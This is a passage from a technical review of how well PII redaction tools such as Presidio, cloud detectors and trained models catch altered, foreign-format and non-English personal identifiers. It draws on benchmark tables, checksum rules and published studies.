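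The result for obfuscated mentions is a poor measure of how much personal data a redactor exposes. Leaving "[NAME]" in the text exposes nothing, but REDACT counts it as a miss, just as it does when the redactor overlooks a real surname with one misread letter. Vats and colleagues don't report the two cases separately.

The drop from 23% to 2% on partial mentions is the strongest evidence here that shortening an identifier prevents Presidio from recognising it. A drop is expected, because no default pattern could match the last four digits of an account number. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to shortening, because partial mentions may also belong to different types or occur in harder records. REDACT's software can change one property at a time while keeping the personal details fixed, but Vats and colleagues left that comparison for later work.

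### Messy sentences and altered values

Zafar and Nowaczyk compared detectors on 100 tidy English sentences and 560 messy ones, all with invented personal data. The messy set has typos, abbreviations, slang, missing punctuation and some Spanish words. The table gives Presidio's recall.

| Type | Found by | Tidy text | Messy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | Pattern | 100% | 100% |
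| IP address | Pattern | 100% | 100% |
| Email address | Pattern | 100% | 95% |
| Phone number | Pattern | 80% | 76% |
| Payment card | Pattern and checksum | 90% | 70% |
| Person | Name tagger | 97% | 95% |
| Place | Name tagger | 73% | 46% |

The perfect score for Social Security numbers is only weak evidence that garbled numbers would be caught. In the examples that Zafar and Nowaczyk print, the sentence around the number is messy, but the number itself has its usual hyphens. A regex ignores the rest of the sentence, so it should do well on such a test. Presidio missed identifiers whose own form had changed, such as "eugenewalker at example dot com", phone numbers with an extension attached, and card numbers with unusual spacing. How often it missed them depends on how often the researchers included such forms in their 56 sentence templates.

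The test counted any overlap as a hit, so these figures overstate how much text a redactor would remove. It also required the correct type, which has the opposite effect. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model in the same test, was credited with only 54% of the payment cards in messy text, largely because it labelled the others as Social Security numbers. A redactor would still have removed those. The name tagger's poor result on places is partly due to invented towns such as "Salaston", which do not appear in any training text.

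De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter more directly on altered values. Its recall was 67% on numbers spelled out as words and 63% on values with odd spacing, but 91% when look-alike characters replaced some of the originals. It reached 98% on email and web addresses written with forms like "[dot]", which Presidio's patterns cannot match. The team did not report scores for unaltered versions of the same sentences, so the loss from each change is unknown. Some groups are also small, and the 96% recall on shortened names such as "J. Lin" comes from 24 examples.

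De Bourcy and colleagues also varied whether the clue to a value's type came before the value ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), after it, or not at all.

| Privacy Filter's recall | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Password or key | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| All eight types | 86% | 71% | 58% |

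Privacy Filter missed about two-thirds of the phone numbers that appeared without surrounding text. A trained model can therefore depend on nearby words even more than Presidio, which needs no trigger word by default.

### Scans, screenshots and speech

The best test on real documents comes from Larson and Leach, who audited RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against US tobacco companies. Researchers have used it for years to train document classifiers. A team read the pages by hand and found sensitive personal data on 15,956 of them, including 2,342 Social Security numbers. Larson and Leach then converted 1,773 annotated pages to text with Amazon's scanning software and ran four detectors on the result. Presidio found the Social Security numbers on 97% of the pages that had them, Google's service on 93%, Amazon's on 77% and Microsoft's Azure service on 70%.

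Most of the misses that Larson and Leach describe come from layout. In some, the label was in a column heading far above the number. In others, there was no label, as in a biographical note that gave the number in brackets after the person's name. Presidio probably did best because it doesn't require a label.

Presidio's 97% score may overstate its performance. Larson and Leach scored whole pages and reported no false alarms, so a stray nine-digit match elsewhere on a page could have counted as a success. About 92% of the pages in the collection carry an identification code from the lawsuits, and Presidio's weakest pattern would match any code with exactly nine digits. The test also covered only a few of the details on these pages. All four services lacked a category for seven of the eleven types that the annotators recorded, including place of birth, marital status and home address.

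Image quality can matter more than layout. *AnonLFI 2.0* (2025) presents a tool that replaces identifiers in computer-security reports with codes. In a test on one report containing a screenshot of a command line, the tool found 13 identifiers and missed 8. Five of the misses came from the text-recognition step, which read the computer name "servidor-web-01", in dark blue on purple, as "seryidor web 01". The detector caused the other three. It had no pattern for a user name joined to a computer name, as in "beatriz.machado@servidor-web-01", left the surname "Machado" in the text, and missed a computer name inside a log line.

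*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) notes that speech transcripts add recognition errors and hesitations. Privacy Filter's 67% recall on spelled-out numbers gives some idea of the difficulty, but de Bourcy and colleagues measured this on clean written sentences, without a caller's pauses and corrections. Call centres sometimes respond by removing too much. The transcripts in *May I Ask Who's Calling?* (2020) had already been filtered for card numbers, birth dates and Social Security numbers. To avoid misses, the filter frequently removed phone numbers and customer IDs as well.

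## Does it recognise identity numbers from outside the United States?

A pattern-based redactor can miss a complete, correctly typed identity number if it has no pattern for the country that issued it. In January 2026, Microsoft's list of Presidio's recognisers covered the United States and ten other countries: Australia, Finland, India, Italy, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Thailand and the United Kingdom. It had no recognisers for identity numbers from Germany, France, Brazil, China or Japan. The March 2026 release, described in Presidio's *Changelog* (2026), added a recogniser for Nigeria's national identity number but none for those five countries.

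Some of the recognisers on the list are off by default. In July 2025 the developers switched off eleven (five for India, four for Australia and one each for Singapore and Spain) because, they said, these caused false alarms in English text. A maintainer, omri374 (2024), had already warned in *Filter recognizers based on locale/country* that running every recogniser takes longer and produces more false positives. A company that relied on the default settings to catch Aadhaar numbers, India's 12-digit identity numbers, lost that check when it upgraded, even if it changed none of its own code.

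Presidio also ties each recogniser to a language. The Spanish and Italian recognisers run only when the caller says the text is in that language, so by default Presidio doesn't check an English email for Spanish identity numbers. *Add country filtering for analyzer recognizers*, a contributor's proposal (Q1ufeng, May 2026), would let callers choose the countries for each request, which would help companies that know where their customers come from.

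With its default settings, Presidio removes some foreign numbers by accident. Its recogniser for US bank accounts matches any unbroken run of 8 to 17 digits, and the default threshold of 0 lets even this weak match through. Presidio therefore replaces an Aadhaar number typed as 12 unbroken digits with `<US_BANK_NUMBER>`. The same number in three groups of four, as it appears on the card, does not fit the bank pattern. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also removes this accidental protection.

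### Coverage in the cloud services

Amazon's coverage depends on which of its services a customer uses. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend detects and redacts 14 new PII entity types* (2022) announced 14 more types of personal data for Comprehend, its text-analysis service. Comprehend then recognised national identifiers from only the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. AWS's *Comprehend / Client / detect_pii_entities* listed the same four countries in April 2026.

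Macie, which scans stored files, covers more than Comprehend. AWS's *Managed data identifiers for PII* lists driving licences from Australia, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and other countries. AWS's list for its message service, SNS, includes driving licences from 31 countries, national identity numbers from Germany, Italy and Spain, and the French INSEE number. All of these need a keyword nearby. SNS can therefore match a German identity number that appears near a suitable keyword, while Comprehend has no category for it.

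Microsoft's lists are longer, and the one for its Azure Language service includes identity numbers from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, China and France, among many others. Google's Sensitive Data Protection has built-in detectors for the French social security number and the British driving licence, and Google Cloud says they use a mix of patterns, checksums, machine learning and context.

Customers often have to request a type of identity number by name. Google Cloud's *InfoTypes and infoType detectors* tells users to specify the built-in detectors they want, and Microsoft gives a request code for each Azure type. Amazon's log service, CloudWatch Logs, scans only for the identifiers in the customer's policy, and some of those also need a two-letter country code, according to AWS's *Personally identifiable information (PII)*. A long list of supported countries is therefore little help to a customer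 who has not requested the right one. The list also doesn't show how often the service finds each type.

### How the formats differ

Most of the formats below come from Microsoft's *System classifications supported in Data Map*, which documents the patterns in Purview.

| Identifier | Form | Information it contains | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security number | 9 digits | None in the newer, random series | No |
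| Argentine national identity number | 8 digits, with or without full stops | None listed | No |
| Austrian social security number | 10 digits | Birth date | Yes, the fourth digit |
| Belgian national number | 11 digits | Birth date and sex | Yes, the last two digits |
| Brazilian taxpayer number (CPF) | 11 digits, as in 123.456.789-09 | None listed | Yes, the last two digits |
| German tax number | 11 digits | None | Yes |
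| Spanish identity number (DNI) | 8 digits and a letter | None | Yes, the letter |
| Thai national identity number | 13 digits | Legal status and district | Yes, the last digit |

Letters can appear anywhere in an identity number. Micro Focus' *Supported National ID Numbers* gives a sample Albanian number, I05101999Q, with a letter at each end. Microsoft describes an Austrian identity card number of 24 characters that may include slashes and plus signs. Service Bremen's *Receive tax identification number* calls the German tax number a "non-speaking number", meaning that nobody can read personal data from it.

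When an identity number contains personal data, masking only the last few digits may leave that data readable. A Belgian number starts with the holder's birth date, and the next three digits form an odd number for men and an even one for women. The first digit of a Thai number can show that the holder is a temporary resident, entered the country illegally or belongs to an ethnic group awaiting citizenship.

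Governments also change their numbering schemes. Brazil has an old identity card number with nine digits and a newer one with 11. Presidio's recogniser for South Korean resident numbers applies the checksum only to numbers issued before October 2020. If it applied the checksum to every number, it would reject about nine in ten of the newer ones.

Even a reasonable rule against impossible birth dates can reject an Austrian number with a correct check digit. Micro Focus' sample number, 1788011550, passes the Austrian checksum, but in the format that Microsoft gives, its last six digits stand for a birth date on the first day of month 15.

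### What a checksum rules out

The letter in a Spanish DNI depends on the remainder when the number is divided by 23. The remainders 0 to 22 correspond, in order, to the letters TRWAGMYFPDXBNJZSQVHLCKE. For 12345678, the remainder is 14, which gives Z, so the full identifier is 12345678Z. The same digits with the letter S fail the check. Changing any single digit changes the remainder, so a DNI with one mistyped digit always fails too.

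A string that passes a checksum is not necessarily an identity number. Suppose that, for each type of identifier, a company scans a million random order numbers that happen to have the right length and format.

| Identifier | Random strings that pass | False matches in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Argentine identity number | All | 1,000,000 |
| US Social Security number | 89% | 889,000 |
| Payment card or Aadhaar number | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
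| Spanish DNI | 1 in 23 | 43,000 |
| International bank account number (IBAN) | 1 in 97 | 10,300 |
| Brazilian CPF | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

Social Security numbers have no checksum, so their figure reflects the valid ranges that Larson and Leach describe. The DNI figure assumes that the final letter is one of the 23 in use. An IBAN also starts with a country code and has a fixed length for each country, which rules out most order numbers before the checksum is tested. Aadhaar and CPF numbers consist only of digits, so order numbers can't be ruled out this way.

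Suppose the same text contains 1,000 genuine identity numbers and the tool finds them all. If one in ten of the other numbers passes the check by chance, the tool produces 101,000 flags, and about 1% are correct. If one in a hundred passes, it produces 11,000 flags, and about 9% are correct. Even a good checksum can leave a reviewer with mostly false alarms when the text contains many other numbers.

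Microsoft Purview uses both checksums and keywords. It gives a German identity card number a confidence of 65 if only the checksum passes, 75 if the pattern matches and a keyword is nearby, and 85 if the checksum passes and a keyword is nearby. A nearby keyword therefore raises the confidence more than a passing checksum does. For the German tax number, the confidence is 75 without a keyword and 85 with one.

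A strict checksum can confuse people who test a tool with invented data, as can Presidio's rejection of well-known sample numbers. Khan (2025) asked in a Microsoft forum post, *What is the logic behind detecting the PII for country spefic*, how Azure decides which country-specific numbers to flag. A volunteer moderator replied that Azure flags a Portuguese citizen card number only if its checksum passes, which explained why one of Khan's examples was flagged and another was not.

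### Staged checks on Thai identity numbers

Sivakorn, Malaivongs and Rujiratanapat (2026), in *Analysis of Personal Data Exposure in Thailand*, used a sequence of checks to find identity numbers that were openly available online. Between March and May 2024, they ran 619 search queries on Google and Bing, downloaded the PDF, spreadsheet and Word files that came up, and extracted the text. Their software then tested each candidate number in three stages:

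1. It converted Thai numerals to the digits 0 to 9 and looked for 13 digits with the expected spaces or hyphens.
2. It multiplied the first 12 digits by 13, 12, 11 and so on down to 2, added the results, and took the remainder after division by 11. It subtracted this remainder from 11 and compared the last digit of the answer with the number's 13th digit.
3. It checked that the first digit was between 1 and 8 and that the next four matched a Thai district or sub-district code.

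For the sample number 1-2345-67891-01-1, the sum in the second stage is 351, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. Subtracting 10 from 11 gives 1, the correct final digit.

The search found 1,263,268 different numbers, equal to about 2% of Thailand's population. About 756,000 were on the government's web domain. The team read the 100 Interior Ministry files with the most numbers, and over 60% were lists of people such as elderly benefit claimants, people with disabilities and disaster victims, so most of the numbers are probably genuine.

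The third stage matters because one in ten random 13-digit numbers passes the checksum by chance. If 1,000 of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes were in use, about 8,000 of a million random numbers would pass all three stages, compared with 100,000 that would pass the first two.

But real data isn't random. Computers often record time as the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970, which now takes 13 digits. Every timestamp from 19 January 2008 (in universal time) begins with 12007. In a Thai identity number, a first digit of 1 means the holder was born since 1984 and the birth was registered on time, and the next four digits, 2007, are the code for the district of Si Racha. About one in ten of that day's timestamps would pass all three stages.

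Sivakorn and colleagues discarded every number that failed a check. That suits a survey trying to avoid false matches, but a redactor that did the same would leave mistyped or misread numbers in the text. A safer redactor would use each check to raise or lower a number's score instead of discarding the number at the first failure.

The three stages need no trigger words. This matters because about 82% of the numbers were in spreadsheets, where the column heading may be far from the value.

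### When one number fits several countries

Many countries use numbers of the same length, so a pattern for one can match another's.

| Digits | Identifiers with that length |
|---|---|
| 8 | Argentine identity number, Austrian driving licence |
| 9 | US Social Security number, US passport, Australian company number, Austrian tax number, Bulgarian driving licence |
| 10 | British health service number, Austrian social security number, Belgian driving licence, US phone number without the country code |
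| 11 | Belgian national number, Brazilian CPF, German tax number, Australian business number |
| 13 | Thai identity number, South Korean resident number, some payment card numbers, timestamps in milliseconds |

Micro Focus' sample Bahraini identity number, 520202236, fits Presidio's weak pattern for US Social Security numbers and passes all its validity rules for them. Checksums prevent some of these mistakes but not all. About one in ten Thai identity numbers also pass the Luhn check for payment cards, and if such a number starts with digits that cards use, Presidio can wrongly label it a payment card with the maximum score of 1.0. Presidio's developers had a similar problem with timestamps and in July 2025 added a rule to stop the payment card recogniser from matching 13-digit ones.

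A wrong label does no harm if the tool removes everything it finds, but it can if the company removes some types of personal data and keeps others. For example, a German firm might remove tax numbers from its support messages but keep phone numbers so that staff can call customers back. If the tool labels an 11-digit tax number as a phone number, the tax number stays in the text.

Columns that mix numbers from several countries cause a different problem in Purview's Data Map, which labels columns in databases and spreadsheets. It applies a built-in Microsoft label only if at least 60% of the column's values match, and customers cannot change that threshold for built-in labels. If a travel company stores passengers' identity numbers in one column, and 40% are Belgian, 35% Brazilian and 25% Argentine, no country reaches 60%. The column could therefore get no identity-number label, even though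 Purview has a pattern for each country.

### Phone numbers, addresses and dates

A phone number's country code identifies its national format. Without the code, a detector has to try the formats of several countries, and the more it tries, the more order numbers it will mistake for phone numbers. Presidio gained logic for country codes in December 2024 and tests for Japanese and Chinese mobile numbers in February 2026. The phone category Microsoft lists for Data Map is for US numbers.

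Address order varies too. Microsoft lists five layouts for Data Map's address model, including "number, street, city" and "street, city, pincode or zipcode". A typical German address puts the house number after the street and the postcode before the city, which matches none of the five. The model may still recognise some German addresses, but Microsoft trained it on an English-language dataset of addresses from around the world. It also works only on columns, not running text.

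Swapping the day and month makes little difference if the tool removes the whole date, but a different calendar can matter more. Thailand counts years in the Buddhist era, in which 2019 is 2562. A pattern that accepts any four-digit year will match a Thai birth date, but one that only accepts years beginning with 19 or 20 will miss it.

### Can custom recognisers fill the gaps?

Developers often respond that users can add the patterns they need. For Presidio, Microsoft's *Customizing recognizer registry from file* explains how to do this in a settings file. The user supplies a regex, a starting score, the language and a list of trigger words. A checksum requires extra program code. According to Microsoft, Presidio generally does not create recognisers that are missing from the file, so the user must also list the ones they want to keep. Someone who lists only a new Brazilian recogniser could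 lose the one for payment cards.

Writing a custom pattern works well for an identity number with a known format and published rules. A programmer can write one for Brazil's CPF number, including both check digits, in an afternoon. Only about one in a hundred random numbers in the CPF format would pass the check, so the pattern should produce fewer false alarms than most of Presidio's own recognisers for US numbers.

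Getting the details right is harder, even for the people who maintain these tools. Presidio's developers corrected the pattern for Italian driving licences in September 2025, because it left out some permitted characters, and again in March 2026, because another mistake made it miss matches. Their Aadhaar recogniser had limited support for separators until September 2025. In February 2026 they dealt with a bug in the trigger-word step, which had treated the "lic" in "duplicate" as short for "licence".

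Someone who speaks the language needs to check the trigger words. Microsoft's keywords for the Austrian social security number include "soziale sicherheit kein", and those for the Belgian passport include "reisepass kein". "Kein" is German for "no" in the sense of "not any", so a person or translation software apparently mistook "no.", the English abbreviation for "number", for the word "no". Both lists also contain correct German terms, which limits the damage, but the mistakes suggest that no German speaker checked them.

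New patterns can also clash with existing ones. On Presidio's discussion board, the user katiejim asked how to remove built-in recognisers that were interfering with industry-specific patterns. The reply showed how to remove the recogniser for Australian tax numbers. Removing it is reasonable for a company with no Australian customers, but if the company later gains some, Presidio may miss their tax numbers.

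Custom recognisers cannot help with a format that nobody knows is in the data. A Canadian insurer may have patterns for every Canadian identifier and still miss a Thai identity number in a claim from a customer who fell ill on holiday, and Presidio's log will not show the omission.

A reviewer can look for unexpected formats by replacing every digit in a sample with 9 and every letter with A, then counting the resulting shapes. A few hundred Spanish DNIs would all show up as 99999999A, which the reviewer could investigate. Rare formats are much harder to find this way. If one message in 10,000 contains a Thai identity number, a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 10% chance of including at least one.

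## How much does it miss in languages other than English?

A redactor can have the right pattern for a number and still miss it because of the surrounding language. The risk is greater for names and places, because the redactor finds them with a model trained on one language or a few.

### Word boundaries and trigger words

Presidio's main Social Security pattern requires a word boundary at each end of the number. The sentences below all give Dana Whitlock's number. The table applies only if Presidio is set to use the pattern on text in these languages.

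| Language | Text | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | `Mi número es 912-34-5678` | Yes | A space comes before the number |
| Chinese | `我的号码：912-34-5678` | Yes | A colon ends a word |
| Chinese | `我的号码是912-34-5678` | No | The character for "is" touches the number |
| Korean | `제 번호는 912-34-5678입니다` | No | The verb is attached to the number |
| Hindi | `मेरा नंबर ९१२-३४-५६७८ है` | No | The pattern accepts only the digits 0 to 9 |

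Python, the programming language Presidio is written in, treats Chinese and Korean characters as letters, so there is no word boundary between one of them and an adjacent digit. Many Chinese writers leave no space around numbers. A programmer can fix this by checking only that no other digit comes directly before or after the match. They can also convert Hindi digits before the search.

Trigger words also need translating, and one translation per language is rarely enough. Hsu and Berlin compiled lists in eight languages to check whether a text names the type of identifier it contains. Their Spanish list has six phrases for a driving licence, including "licencia de manejo" and "carnet de conducir", and its tax number terms include the abbreviations NIF (Spain), RFC (Mexico) and CUIT (Argentina). Their Telugu list has three spellings of "passport". German writes compound words without spaces,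 so a tool that searches for "Sozialversicherung" (social insurance) as a whole word will not find it in "Sozialversicherungsnummer".

At thresholds above 0.5, Presidio redacts even a hyphenated Social Security number only if it finds a trigger word, so an English list of trigger words protects English speakers better than German speakers.

### Why names are harder

English marks names with capital letters, and a model trained on English learns to use them. Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Thai have no capitals, while German capitalises every noun. Chinese and Thai also put no spaces between words, so the software has to decide where a name starts and ends before labelling it.

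Names change form in many languages. In Polish, "with Anna Kowalska" is "z Anną Kowalską", and in Finnish the surname Virtanen becomes Virtasen in the possessive. A tagger may recognise one form and miss another. If the redactor replaces names with hashes so that analysts can follow a person through a text, each form gets a different hash, so one person appears to be several.

All five detectors that Vats and colleagues tested on REDACT, their 25-language benchmark, did poorly on parts of names, but some of those errors may be in the benchmark's labels. Chinese and Hungarian put the family name first, many Spanish speakers have two surnames, and Russians have a patronymic, a middle name formed from the father's first name. Vats and colleagues wrote rules for these structures, but the dataset still failed its own quality check on splitting names into parts, mostly because of patronymics, compound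 surnames and unusual name orders.

People also mix languages within a message. Presidio takes one language setting per request, so it applies the same name tagger and recognisers to the whole of a message that is half Spanish and half English. REDACT includes mixed-language records, but Vats and colleagues report no separate scores for them.

### The same people in English, Spanish and Chinese

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether redaction protects people equally well in English, Spanish and Simplified Chinese. GPT-4.1 wrote 50 conversations in Spanish and 50 in Simplified Chinese, based on profiles from the English test. Each conversation plainly stated one direct identifier and five other facts, such as a birth date or occupation, in standard form. After redaction, GPT-4.1 tried to recover these details. A person counted as re-identified if it recovered the direct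 identifier or enough of the other facts to single that person out in the US population.

| Redactor | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presidio | 48% | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Azure | 16% | 14% | 14% |

The sample is only 50 synthetic conversations, so each conversation accounts for two percentage points and the changes for Azure and GPT-4.1 are negligible. The rise for Presidio is too large to be chance. If the English figure also comes from 50 conversations, its 95% confidence intervals are roughly 35% to 61% for English and 76% to 94% for Spanish. Azure's figures are low partly because it redacts heavily, which also removes harmless words.

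Krčo and colleagues suggest that Presidio did worse because spaCy's models are weaker outside English. They had replaced its English model with spaCy's large Spanish or Chinese one. That is plausible, but the patterns may also explain part of the rise. Presidio's recogniser for US Social Security numbers is set to English by default. The profiles describe Americans, so some of the Spanish and Chinese conversations contain these numbers. If changing the language switched off that recogniser, the people whose numbers appear would be exposed however well spaCy tagged names. In Chinese, the word-boundary problem could have the same effect.

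Dates are another possible cause. spaCy's English and Chinese models label dates, but its Spanish models have only four labels (person, place, organisation and miscellaneous), so a birth date written out in Spanish could easily get through. In plainly worded English text, most of the remaining risk came from facts such as occupation, because the tools had usually removed the direct identifier. Krčo and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for Spanish and Chinese, which would show whether the patterns or the taggers failed.

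### Numbers in eight languages

Hsu and Berlin at Cisco show that trained models can also miss numbers when the language changes. They measured recall on AI4Privacy for each language, using only examples that were personal data under both the original labels and their own stricter ones. The comparison with Fastino's GLiNER2 covers payment card, driving licence, passport and tax numbers. The comparison with Nvidia's GLiNER covers payment card, social security and tax numbers.

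| Language | Fastino's GLiNER2 | Cisco's model, same types | Nvidia's GLiNER | Cisco's model, same types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78% | 99% | 88% | 98% |
| French | 73% | 99% | 63% | 98% |
| English | 68% | 99% | 66% | 100% |
| Spanish | 67% | 98% | 67% | 97% |
| Dutch | 62% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| German | 53% | 99% | 62% | 99% |
| Hindi | 28% | 77% | 41% | 65% |
| Telugu | 26% | 67% | 51% | 65% |

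GLiNER2's recall fell from 0.68 in English to 0.28 in Hindi and 0.26 in Telugu. Even Cisco's model, which found nearly all the identifiers in the six European languages, missed between a quarter and a third of those in Hindi and Telugu. English has no special advantage among the European languages, and both GLiNER models did best in Italian.

These figures overstate what a redactor would leave in the text. Hsu and Berlin counted a detection only if the model chose the right category, and they report that most of the identifiers the GLiNER models missed had been given the wrong label. One Hindi example translates as "Your income tax number is 88415.99447". Nvidia's model labelled the number as a bank routing code, so a redactor that removes identifiers of every category would still have removed it.

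The number in the example uses the ordinary digits 0 to 9 and would look the same in an English sentence. Only the words that identify it are in Hindi, and a model that can't interpret them has to classify the number from its digits alone.

### Customer messages and names in general text

Uppala evaluated OpenAI's Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. The best comparison with Presidio uses Kiji, a set of invented customer-support messages with up to 846 test examples per language. Uppala gave Presidio a matching spaCy model for each language and counted a detection as correct only if it covered the exact span of text.

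| Language | Presidio, F1 | Privacy Filter, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| French | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| German | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Presidio's performance drops much less in Spanish here than in RAT-Bench. The datasets and measures both differ. F1 averages over identifiers, so a few extra misses barely change it, whereas RAT-Bench counts a whole conversation as a failure if one direct identifier is left in.

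Privacy Filter's scores are steady across these four languages, and it also reached 0.61 in Dutch and 0.53 in Danish. Its results vary far more on MultiCoNER, a collection of general text in 12 languages. Uppala scored only people's names.

| Language | Privacy Filter, F1 on names |
|---|---|
| English | 0.40 |
| German | 0.32 |
| Hindi | 0.27 |
| French | 0.25 |
| Spanish | 0.20 |
| Swedish | 0.20 |
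| Bengali | 0.20 |
| Chinese | 0.14 |
| Portuguese | 0.07 |
| Italian | 0.05 |
| Farsi | 0.04 |
| Ukrainian | 0.03 |

Uppala concludes that Privacy Filter's performance collapses in non-Latin scripts and advises against using it for them, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Hindi scored higher than five of the seven languages in Latin script, and Italian did almost as badly as Farsi. Farsi is the only language in the table that uses Arabic script, and Ukrainian is the only one that uses Cyrillic.

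The low scores also don't measure how often Privacy Filter would miss a customer's name. OpenAI built it to find private people, so it may by design skip some of the well-known people in encyclopaedic text. In English, it found only 28% of the names in this collection.

Uppala tested whether the differences arise because words in unfamiliar scripts may break into more tokens, which could make names harder to recognise. The token counts do not consistently match the scores. Ukrainian has 2.16 tokens per word and scored very low, but Farsi scored almost as badly with 1.65, not far above English at 1.40. Bengali has the most, at 2.42, and scored much better than Ukrainian or Farsi. Uppala thinks the amount of training text in each language is the likelier cause, but could not measure it.

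A small amount of training in the target language helped a great deal. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa on 100 labelled Kiji examples in each of three languages, and its F1 reached 0.76 in French and Spanish and 0.83 in German, all higher than Privacy Filter's. With 1,000 examples, it reached between 0.86 and 0.89. Some of this gain may come from learning patterns in the invented messages. Uppala also describes scoring XLM-RoBERTa with a looser matching rule that accepted overlapping spans, so its lead over Privacy Filter may be smaller than the difference in scores.

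### The same medical records in ten languages

Text in one language may be harder to redact than text in another, so a fair comparison needs the same documents in each. *MultiGraSCCo* (Baroud, Otto and colleagues, 2026) provides such a set, built from 63 synthetic German medical records. GPT-4.1 translated the records into nine languages, replacing names of people, streets and cities with ones that suited a country where the language is spoken. Tags around each identifier preserved 99.8% of the labels in translation. Doctors and medical students who spoke both languages rated the translations 6.3 out of 7 for overall quality.

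Baroud and colleagues trained and tested mmBERT, a small multilingual model, rather than a ready-made redactor such as Presidio. They trained it either on the German records alone or on records in the language being tested. The scores below cover names, dates, addresses and other details on the HIPAA list, plus professions, and give credit for partial matches.

| Test language | F1, trained on German | F1, trained on the test language |
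|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| French | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Italian | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Persian | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Turkish | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The differences between languages almost disappeared once the model had training examples in the language being tested. That is good evidence that the gaps come largely from training data, not from Turkish or Persian names being unusually hard to find. Script again explains little, since the model trained only on German did better in Arabic than in Polish or Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet as German does.

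A small amount of Turkish text was also enough to close most of the gap. Adding a quarter of the available Turkish training data (about ten records' worth of sentences) to the German data raised F1 over all labelled details from 0.72 to 0.83. Adding all of it raised F1 to 0.87.

But the scores after training in the test language are probably too high. Baroud and colleagues split the records into sentences before dividing them between training and testing, so the same patient's name could appear in both, and a model could recognise it from its training data. They also corrected typing errors and expanded abbreviations before translation, so these records are tidier than real ones.

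F1 fell more for indirect details, such as family circumstances, when the training was in German only. In Arabic, it was 0.62, compared with 0.75 after training on Arabic. Such details can be worded in many ways, so a model learns less from one language that it can apply in another.

The team in this study also trained a separate model for each language. The Turkish one, which ignores capitals, scored 0.76, the lowest of the ten, while mmBERT scored 0.93 on the same Turkish text. The two models differ in other ways, so capitals may explain only part of the gap. Arabic and Persian have no capitals, yet their single-language models scored 0.95 and 0.94. A model can evidently manage without capitals if it was trained on text without them, but that doesn't help an English-trained tagger when a customer types everything in lower case.

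### Thirteen locales and 25 languages

Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, tried to make up for missing training data by combining patterns with a language model. Their system, RECAP, covers 13 locales (a language as used in one country) and more than 300 types of personal data. It works in three phases:

1. Regexes written for each locale find numbers and other structured identifiers, while GPT-4o looks for names, addresses, usernames and passwords.
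2. When several regexes match the same string, GPT-4o reads the surrounding text and picks one label.
3. The software removes certain matches that lie inside longer ones, such as an "age" that is really a house number, and GPT-4o checks the remaining ages and card security codes in context.

The team tested RECAP on between 45 and about 150 texts per locale, which experts had written and filled with invented personal data. Average F1 rose from 0.51 after the first phase to 0.59 after the second and 0.66 after the third. In Hindi, the last phase raised precision from 43% to 78%, while recall rose only from 61% to 63%. The patterns had produced many false alarms, and GPT-4o removed many of them.

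Rajgarhia and colleagues compared the result with GPT-4o alone and with a ready-made name tagger for each locale. They counted a detection as correct only if its span matched exactly. The table shows F1 scores for seven of the locales.

| Locale | Name tagger | GPT-4o alone | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, Belgium | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Dutch, Netherlands | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Swedish | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
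| Hindi | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Vietnamese | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Arabic, United Arab Emirates | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The name taggers had a different and possibly easier task than RECAP. In Vietnamese, the tagger scored higher than RECAP, but its score covers 242 labelled items and RECAP's covers 2,250. The team warns that the label sets don't match. Its results also list the same tagger counts for Brazil and Portugal, which is probably a copying error. The comparison between RECAP and GPT-4o alone is sounder because both had to find the full set of types. RECAP did better in all 13 locales.

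RECAP still found only 61% of the labelled items on average, and 45% in Vietnamese, although it may have found some of the missed items but marked their boundaries slightly wrong. The study has no English test, so it cannot show how much of this loss is due to language. Scores for the two Dutch-language locales differ by 0.21, which suggests that other factors matter as much. The gap is perhaps due to different national identifiers or to Belgium having only 45 texts.

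REDACT covers the most languages, with 40 test records in each of 25. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest F1 scores in every language, and Presidio had the lowest. GLiNER and Privacy Filter were in between and changed places in a few languages. Because Presidio came last in every language, one unusual language is unlikely to explain its poor overall score. But it came last even in English, and it lacks recognisers for many of REDACT's data types, so its rank is weak evidence of how much its performance drops when the language changes.

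### Unequal protection within English

A name tagger can also fail some people more often than others in English text. In *Behind the Mask* (2022), Mansfield and colleagues tested three ready-made redactors by putting names associated with different groups into customer-service sentences. All three had error rates that differed significantly between groups, and the rates were highest for names associated with Black people and with Asian and Pacific Islander people. An open-source system had smaller differences than the commercial ones.

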